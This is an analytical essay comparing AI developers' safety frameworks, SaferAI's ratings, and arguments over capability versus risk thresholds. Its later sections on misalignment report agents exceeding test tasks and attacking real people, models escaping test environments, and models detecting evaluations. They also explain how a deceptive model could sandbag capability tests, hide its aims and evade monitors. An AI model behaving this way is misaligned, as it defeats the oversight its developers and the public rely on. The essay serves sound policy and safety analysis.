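SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale of 0 to 5. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above 4. The raters used everything the companies had published, including research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results).

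In 2025, SaferAI began giving its ratings as percentages and basing them only on the frameworks. It gave three reasons for excluding other documents. A framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, so counting all their publications would favour them. Model cards also vary so much in detail, even within one company, that raters could not compare them consistently.

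On 17 July 2025, SaferAI released its first results under the new rules, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind to take second place. Campos said that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Google DeepMind's fall may therefore be due as much to the new rules as to anything the company did.

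| Developer | July 2025 | Full study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

A company that copied every best practice would score 53% according to SaferAI's website, as reported in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, and 54% according to the full study. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study, so the one-point drops in Anthropic's and Meta's scores probably come from SaferAI revising its own ratings. If so, a one-point gap between two companies means very little.

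### What xAI and Google DeepMind took out

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, and METR (2025) still listed it as a draft in March. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released its model Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework followed in August, and the thresholds were gone.

The order of events looks bad for xAI, but it does not prove that Grok 4's results prompted the changes. The draft was not binding, and its thresholds may have been badly chosen. xAI could have explained this, but SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes.

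xAI weakened other promises at the same time. In the draft it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it "may" give vetted experts unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may notify them. xAI had also committed to sharing evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

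xAI dropped capability thresholds. The August framework kept its severity figure for misuse, so on paper xAI had moved slightly closer to writing in terms of risk. But it had removed the test scores that outsiders could have used to tell when a model needed stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind made similar changes in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. The previous version had defined one threshold for AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into a single threshold that has none. It added a provision that lets it justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. SaferAI lowered the company's marks for risk tolerance because of that provision and the vaguer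 definitions.

These changes barely affect the total scores. Numerical thresholds for capabilities and other risk indicators count for about 2% of the overall score, so a company could delete all of them and lose two points at most. SaferAI's side-by-side comparison of the old and new wording is much more informative than the scores.

### How much the scores can bear

SaferAI developed the benchmark itself. Campos, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, three of the study's six authors, also helped write the framework that the criteria come from. A developer that manages risk differently will score badly even if its approach works. SaferAI calls the benchmark aspirational, and a score of 34% does not mean that a developer is one-third of the way to safety.

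SaferAI's finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than its percentage scores because it doesn't depend on how SaferAI weights its criteria. Readers can check the finding against the published frameworks, and a single framework that includes a probability alongside a severity would refute it.

Another problem is that SaferAI scores what companies promise, and a developer may do more or less in private than it has written down. SaferAI argues that developers ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score at least means that the framework describes inadequate risk management. But developers now have a legal reason to write less, because California's Senate Bill 53 allows a company to be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Since vague promises are harder to violate, a developer could use them to lower both its legal exposure and its SaferAI score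 without changing its practices. SaferAI responds that this kind of exposure is what makes a framework useful for accountability.

The ratings also depend on the raters' judgment. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for external audit because outsiders will review roughly every year whether it has followed its procedures. OpenAI got 50% for outside checks on its security controls and safeguards. Anthropic's reviewers do not assess whether the safeguards work, so another rater could reasonably prefer OpenAI's arrangement. If the two scores were swapped, OpenAI would narrowly rank first overall.

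SaferAI also appears not to have fully updated the study. In its summary of Google DeepMind, it praises the company for involving three named safety councils in its decisions. Elsewhere in the study, it lowers a mark because version 3.0 no longer names them.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It ranked G42 third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, which is awkward for a rater that worked on the text. This has little effect on the wider findings, since removing G42 would lower the score for copying every best practice by only about 1.5 points. Even with SaferAI's help, G42's framework did not set a risk tolerance, and it scored 7% on that measure.

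The most serious limitation of these ratings is their age. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and finished its assessment before the rewrite of February 2026. It gave Anthropic 50% for its commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. If that mark dropped to zero, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and fall behind OpenAI, though its new Risk Reports and plans for outside review might gain it points elsewhere. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining the rewrite at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the scores in the full study are no longer its latest.

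### How other ratings compare

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies on much more than their frameworks, including the tests they run, their safety research and their preparations against theft and misaligned models. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies broadly, but one of its six areas is safety frameworks, so its grades in that area are more comparable to SaferAI's ratings.

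| Developer | SaferAI, full study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D |

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree most about Meta. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about risk modelling and about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gave Meta 1% for risk assessment and Google DeepMind 29%. The ratings can both be right, because Meta had made better written commitments but, by Stein-Perlman's account, was doing far less to assess risks.

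The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade developers' frameworks, but the scoring was done by the institute's own panel of outside experts, who could weight the indicators as they liked. The panel saw evidence up to 3 June 2026, including Anthropic's rewritten policy. One member wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still got the highest grade because its framework was the most detailed.

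SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the companies in a fairly similar order, so the gap between SaferAI's 34% and the Institute's B- comes mostly from how much each expects of a good framework. The Institute's grades also reflect more than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one and still got a D-, partly for signing general safety commitments and partly for having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI rated only developers that had published a framework, so its 18% median excludes such companies.

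The Future of Life Institute's panel reached conclusions about thresholds that match SaferAI's. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable and link them to levels of risk. It also wants OpenAI to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already criticized companies for lacking measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

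This agreement is weaker support for SaferAI than it appears. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) sorts companies' policies under SaferAI's own headings, including "Setting a Risk Tolerance", so experts who read it are likely to notice that the tolerance is missing. They still had to decide for themselves how much that mattered, and in 2026 they included setting one among their main recommendations to four of the five leading developers.

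## Why developers rely on capability triggers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has made the developers' joint case for capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky made a longer case in three essays in 2024. He helped METR develop the idea of a safety framework in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

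### The reasons developers give

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" between training compute thresholds and risk thresholds. The Forum says risk is hard to estimate because past data is lacking, AI may fail in new ways, and its effects depend on how people and institutions respond to it. It concedes that a capability threshold can miss how people use a model after release. It objects to relying on risk thresholds now, but thinks they could offer a more direct basis for decisions once reliable methods exist.

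In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum adds that safety frameworks have to cover models nobody has built yet. A nuclear engineer can start from the failure rates of existing components, but a developer preparing for a future model has to rely on threat analysis and expert opinion. A capability threshold suits this situation because the developer knows in advance what will make safeguards necessary and doesn't have to pay for them long before any model needs them.

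According to the Forum, frameworks typically have a second threshold. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release or further training. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

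A figure for acceptable risk would belong at this second threshold. The Forum's reasons explain well why developers use capabilities to decide when stronger safeguards are needed. They help less in deciding whether those safeguards are sufficient, because someone at the company still has to conclude that the remaining risk is low enough, however hard that risk is to estimate.

In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky calls a capability threshold and its required safeguards an "if-then commitment". He argues that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year will think the commitment brings important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will think the commitment requires little more than some testing. The commitment also gives test designers a clear target and helps security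 teams plan.

In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. Although it includes a probability, this is still a capability threshold, because the 10% is the chance of success for someone who tries, and the threshold doesn't account for how many people would try.

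In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that developers had published their capability thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He didn't blame them, because researching every part of a framework first could have taken years while models kept improving. He proposed that a capability deserves a threshold if, without strong safeguards, it would create a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion in damage or a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

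Karnofsky's criteria would be a risk threshold if they specified probabilities. For example, if "substantial" meant 10% and "nontrivial" meant 1%, both criteria would correspond to $1 billion in expected damage. He uses them to decide which capabilities need a threshold, much as GovAI recommends using risk thresholds.

In his other essay from that December, Karnofsky compares safety frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. Nuclear regulators can assess a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, but Karnofsky thinks well-grounded figures for AI and weapons may be impossible to get until dangerous models exist. He expects that if companies didn't make vague commitments today, they would mostly make none. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the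 questions they list as open.

This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't favour capability thresholds over risk thresholds. A developer could also publish a rough risk threshold, label it a first attempt and revise it every year. It would have some reason to hesitate, since readers may take a published probability of catastrophe more seriously than the people who wrote it do.

Developers also stress in their documents how new the field is. Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory, and OpenAI called the levels in its first one speculative. Meta built its framework around harmful outcomes and threat scenarios, which the Forum sees as a way to deal with abilities that are both useful and dangerous. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of future safeguards proved too rigid.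 OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework, which includes capability thresholds, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### What outsiders suspect

Outsiders have less flattering explanations. Papadatos thought that vaguer thresholds made it easier for Anthropic to change its standards. California's fines for breaking a published framework give large developers a reason to avoid precise promises. If a company published the probability of mass death it accepts, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer could easily quote it. The Forum mentions none of these reasons, and they are hard to test because a company that distrusts risk estimates and a company that fears bad publicity could publish the same framework.

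*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises frameworks for stating no acceptable level of residual risk and for including no plan to quantify their estimates. The missing plan is more telling, because if immature methods were the only obstacle, one would expect developers to explain how they will improve them. The Forum partly answers this by listing standard risk assessment methods among its members' projects, but it gives no date or target.

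### GovAI's four objections and its replies

In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out four objections to risk thresholds and answered each one. They took the unreliability of risk estimates most seriously. With few incidents to count, analysts depend on modelling and expert judgment, which work worst for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and how capable those attackers are.

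Proponents of risk thresholds reply that better methods and data on near misses and small-scale harm would improve the estimates, and that companies should rely on the thresholds only as far as the estimates are reliable. The gap in knowledge between developers and governments looks easiest to fix, because a government could give developers a range for the number of likely attackers without revealing its sources. SaferAI has already shown that analysts can model cyber risk, though its estimates have very wide ranges.

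This objection partly applies to capability thresholds too. A developer that sets its threshold at the point where a model can help people with undergraduate degrees has made some judgment about how many such people might attack and how much harm they could do, and that judgment doesn't become more reliable because the developer leaves it unwritten.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that a supplier can't foresee all the consequences and shouldn't have to answer for them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept the concern but point out that courts already deal with it, because causing a harm is not enough by itself to make someone liable. A regulator would likewise have to specify which effects a risk threshold covers.

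Developers have already done much of this narrowing. The Forum recommends that safety frameworks cover severe, credible risks that AI increases more than existing tools do and that could cause harm quickly or irreversibly. Its members concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. If a developer can set capability thresholds for these dangers, the variety of AI's other uses is a weak reason not to set risk thresholds for them too.

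The objection about incentives is that a company that must keep risk below a limit will want a low estimate, and the uncertainty gives it room to produce one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve more assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate. This works less well if all the assessors are biased in the same direction. If five assessors each underestimate their step's probability by 20%, the combined figure falls to about a third of what it should be.

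Capability thresholds create the same incentive. A company that must add expensive safeguards or pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The problem therefore arises whenever exceeding a limit would burden the company, whatever the limit measures.

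The last objection is that people will struggle to agree on the value judgments, such as how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when little is known. GovAI's researchers answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. The researchers see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early.

The Forum agrees that the trade-offs need public debate and thinks developers should not have the final word on them. This is a fair reason for a company not to decide what society should accept, but a weaker reason for not disclosing what the company itself accepts, since that would inform the debate. However, participants in the OECD workshop warned that a precise probability can hide how much a threshold depends on value judgments.

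### Whether aviation and nuclear power are good models

The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held that workshop at the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. People from aviation and nuclear power, who use probabilistic limits in their work, met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Forum, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. The OECD write-up, which doesn't attribute views to individuals, includes the advice to "beware the analogy", because frontier AI is new by definition, keeps changing, has a short record of incidents and has no single use. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

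The reply shows that an industry can start estimating risk before it has a long record. The American reactor study of 1975 was useful despite serious faults. But engineers can study a reactor design for decades, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months, before anyone has learned how much harm the old one caused. Some of the evidence would still apply to the new model. For example, the number of people who want to carry out a biological attack doesn't change because a company releases a new model, so one estimate of it could serve for several models.

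Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger, because cybercrime has a long history and autonomous AI has almost none. This suggests introducing risk thresholds one domain at a time, starting with cyberattacks. They also noted that governments and other organisations can test capabilities themselves. This is an advantage of capability thresholds, because an outside body can check a score by repeating the test but has no comparable way to check an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000.

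### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Developers defend capability thresholds mainly by arguing that they are easier to measure, but Anthropic's experience weakened that defence. When it released version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic reported a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

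Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company added the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger. Instead, governments moved slowly and gave more weight to competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

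The rewrite removed Anthropic's implied commitment to pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable. Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals could set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, GovAI staff writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic also said the old policy created an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so could have forced a pause.

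Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises to maintain its existing safeguards, publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and issue Risk Reports. It also made some promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That month it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report.

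In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. The February version described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new one covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so it is stricter about severity. But a model now has to take the place of scarce specialists, which may be harder than the earlier condition of significantly helping a team. Without an estimate of risk, readers can't tell whether the threshold as a whole became stricter.

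### How close Risk Reports come to a limit on risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of the analysis that advocates of risk thresholds want. Anthropic must assess both the residual risk from each threat and the overall risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The reports cover all public models and some that only Anthropic's staff use.

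If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must add an analysis of marginal risk to its report. It has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide.

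This rule has some features of a risk threshold. When the industry's risk is "high", Anthropic must meet extra requirements before it can rely on marginal risk, and board approval is close to one of the consequences GovAI suggested. But Anthropic doesn't define "high", and it decides for itself whether the industry has reached that level. The rule also doesn't limit how much of the industry's risk may come from Anthropic.

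In August 2026, Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low". Because the company had not stated the most risk it would accept, readers could not tell how much closer this brought it to that limit. Under the current policy, the new rating had no fixed consequence, and no rating would automatically stop a release.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment, honour it and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use its exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own marginal risk was small. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks.

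They particularly valued the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why Anthropic decided to proceed, which they said no other frontier developer provided in a structured way. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would provoke the same reaction as a pause. They wrote that Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level.

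Their other main concern was that Anthropic still grades its own work. The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Otherwise, it requires one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from properly judging the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, but it judged that its newest released model had not. The policy's wording doesn't make clear whether the statement to investors is enough to trigger a review without a request from the Trust.

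For advocates of risk thresholds, the new policy assesses risk better but limits it less. Because a bad finding no longer forces Anthropic to pause, the company can be more candid in a Risk Report, but the finding also constrains it less. Restoring the limit would again tempt a company to understate the risk, unless someone outside the company made the estimate or could reject it.

### Clauses about competitors

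Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if rivals are less careful. The argument for this is that voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky worries that responsible developers will keep to their commitments while irresponsible ones rush ahead. He suggests an escape clause for early, voluntary frameworks, and thinks that in the long run governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

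The clauses differ in how easily a company can use them. Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's clause, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the versions in force in mid-2025.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" is developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
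| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more cautious than the other developer and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise; must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
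| Google, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety | Must delay highly capable models until it has a strong case of its own or matches those competitors |

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are stricter than the criticised sentence suggests, but a company could meet them and still leave the public badly protected. In the invented biological example, suppose a rival offers the twenty groups the same help with no safeguards. If all the groups can switch to the rival's model, OpenAI could truthfully say that relaxing its own safeguards would add almost no risk. Once OpenAI had relaxed them, the rival could truthfully say that restoring safeguards would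 remove almost no risk, since the groups could switch to OpenAI's model. The companies could remove the risk if both applied safeguards.

A further provision let Google lower its security level for a model whose abilities resemble those of widely available models that have not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The absence of past harm is weak evidence that the risk of a rare catastrophe is low. A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has a 99% chance of causing none in its first year.

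The Forum acknowledges that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone. It suggests that each developer commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. This could stop a decline if the baseline means the practice of the more careful companies, but it adds almost nothing if the baseline means the practice of the least careful one.

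Anthropic's 2026 version reverses the usual clause by starting from a lower level of promised safeguards and committing the company to do more when competitors do. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. Williams and Freund welcomed this as support for a "race to the top".

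The promises to delay are harder to trigger. One requires strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there were four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be about 41%. The other promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model.

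Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although that may be when safeguards matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. It also expects to often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

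## Risk thresholds for misalignment and loss of control

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. At worst, misalignment leads to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. An analyst estimating the risk of biological or cyber misuse can start with the number of attackers and ask how much the model helps each one. Misalignment has no attackers to count because the danger comes from the model itself, and it can arise on the developer's own computers before any customer has access.

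### Why this risk is so hard to estimate

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control, so analysts have no base rate for estimating the risk. They have only a growing list of smaller incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one from its own testing in August 2026. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had given AI agents internet access to test their hacking skills, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its security before resuming most of its work.

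OpenAI's models also left their test environment in 2026 and attacked other organisations. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The executives told them testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, an analyst could treat such incidents as near misses and multiply how often they happen by the chance that one turns into a catastrophe. Developers could make the frequency easier to estimate by publishing how many test runs they carry out. Nobody has data on the chance of escalation, because every incident so far has stopped far short of catastrophe.

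The risk also has no natural baseline because it did not exist before AI. It can only be compared with the risk from other AI models, which makes risk creep more likely.

Mistakes in setting a threshold for loss of control may be impossible to correct. A regulator that sets its limit for ransomware too high will learn this from the first year's losses, but nobody could revise the limit after an irreversible loss of control.

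The harm may also come long after the model's misbehaviour. Anthropic defines its threshold by the possibility of sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model working inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor. A limit on this risk must account for both the probability of sabotage and how much the sabotage would raise the probability of a later catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of sabotage is 1 in 1,000, and it would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. One year of use then adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe might not come for a decade, and the sabotage might go unnoticed until then.

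Finally, unlike a reactor valve, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for this threshold but says it cannot guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once AI systems can automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. At that point, Anthropic wants developers to examine whether AI systems have tampered with the key evidence.

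### What developers say they will accept

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains conditions for accepting misalignment risk. Version 3.0 covered misalignment in a separate, exploratory section and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at its misalignment levels. The new version merges misalignment with automated AI research and adds a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for misalignment when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

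Google DeepMind can then accept the risk on either of two grounds. The first is that safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level", which is circular as a limit because the framework doesn't define an acceptable level. The second is that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make significant harm a material risk. This comes closer to a risk threshold because it refers to a likelihood, but "very unlikely" is undefined and could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

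The conditions cover release and high-risk use inside the company, but not further development, so a model that crossed the threshold during training could stay in training without meeting them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

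Other developers had offered less when SaferAI rated them. xAI had set no risk tolerance for loss of control. The twelve companies' median score was 6% for assurance measures, which provide positive evidence that a model is safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and notes that companies typically describe open research directions instead.

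### Assurance processes and safety cases

SaferAI's framework has a separate category of safeguards, called assurance processes, for cases where security and misuse filters are not enough. These processes must provide affirmative evidence of safety. A developer would have to show why its tests would have found a problem if there had been one, not just report that they found nothing wrong.

In 2023 Campos had asked for the same burden of proof and a stated maximum probability for the risk. Anthropic adopted the burden of proof but did not set a maximum probability. Its earlier policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". The 2026 policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out the kind of sabotage it describes.

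Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore depends on first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without that decision, reviewers can check whether the evidence supports each step of the argument, but they can't tell whether the system is safe enough.

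SaferAI's study distinguishes three kinds of argument that a safety case for frontier AI can use:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause the harm.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the capabilities and tried to use them.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

Anthropic's recommendations draw on all three. They mention tests showing that a model cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, restrictions and monitoring inside the company, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

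The arguments look much stronger together than they may be. As an invented example, suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its model would attempt sabotage at some point in a year, a 10% chance that it is capable enough to succeed against weak oversight, and a 10% chance that the company's monitoring would miss it. If these are independent, the chance that all three lines of defence fail is

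5% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

But a model that is very good at deception could defeat all of them by hiding its aims from the alignment tests, underperforming in the capability tests (sandbagging) and evading the monitor. If the developer puts the chance of having such a model at 1%, the total rises to about 1 in 95, and almost all of it comes from that possibility. A safety case without numbers could present three apparently solid arguments without revealing this shared weakness.

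### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model *n* tasks in which it could attempt sabotage, and it never does. This is evidence that the model rarely attempts sabotage, and statistics can say how strong the evidence is. If the model's true failure rate is *p* per task and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. With any higher failure rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore

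*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. If the developer sees one failure instead of none, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Failure rate the developer wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

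A developer can automate 30,000 trials, and if the model attempts no sabotage in any of them, the developer can bound the rate of attempts at 1 in 10,000 tasks. Risk thresholds, however, limit catastrophes per year. If the model does a million sensitive tasks a year, that rate allows 100 sabotage attempts. The expected number of catastrophes would then stay below 1 in 10,000 a year only if fewer than one in a million attempts led to catastrophe, which the trials don't measure. To rely on the trials alone, the developer would need to show a rate of attempts below 1 in 10 billion, which would take about 30 billion trials without a sabotage attempt.

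The trials must also be independent. If a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, it has 30,000 results. But if the scenario largely determines what the model does, the developer learns little more than it would from 300 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 100. The result applies only to the model tested, so the developer must start the count again when it trains a new one.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the trials represent real use. The most important situation to test is a real opportunity to do lasting damage without getting caught. No responsible developer would give a model that opportunity, so developers have to stage it, and the model may detect that it is staged.

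### Models that recognise tests

Models often notice that they are being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the tools indicated that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing the suspicion down. So a developer cannot solve the problem by discarding the trials in which the model mentions being tested.

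Suspicion of being evaluated had become more common by the end of the year. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the new model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of the same model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

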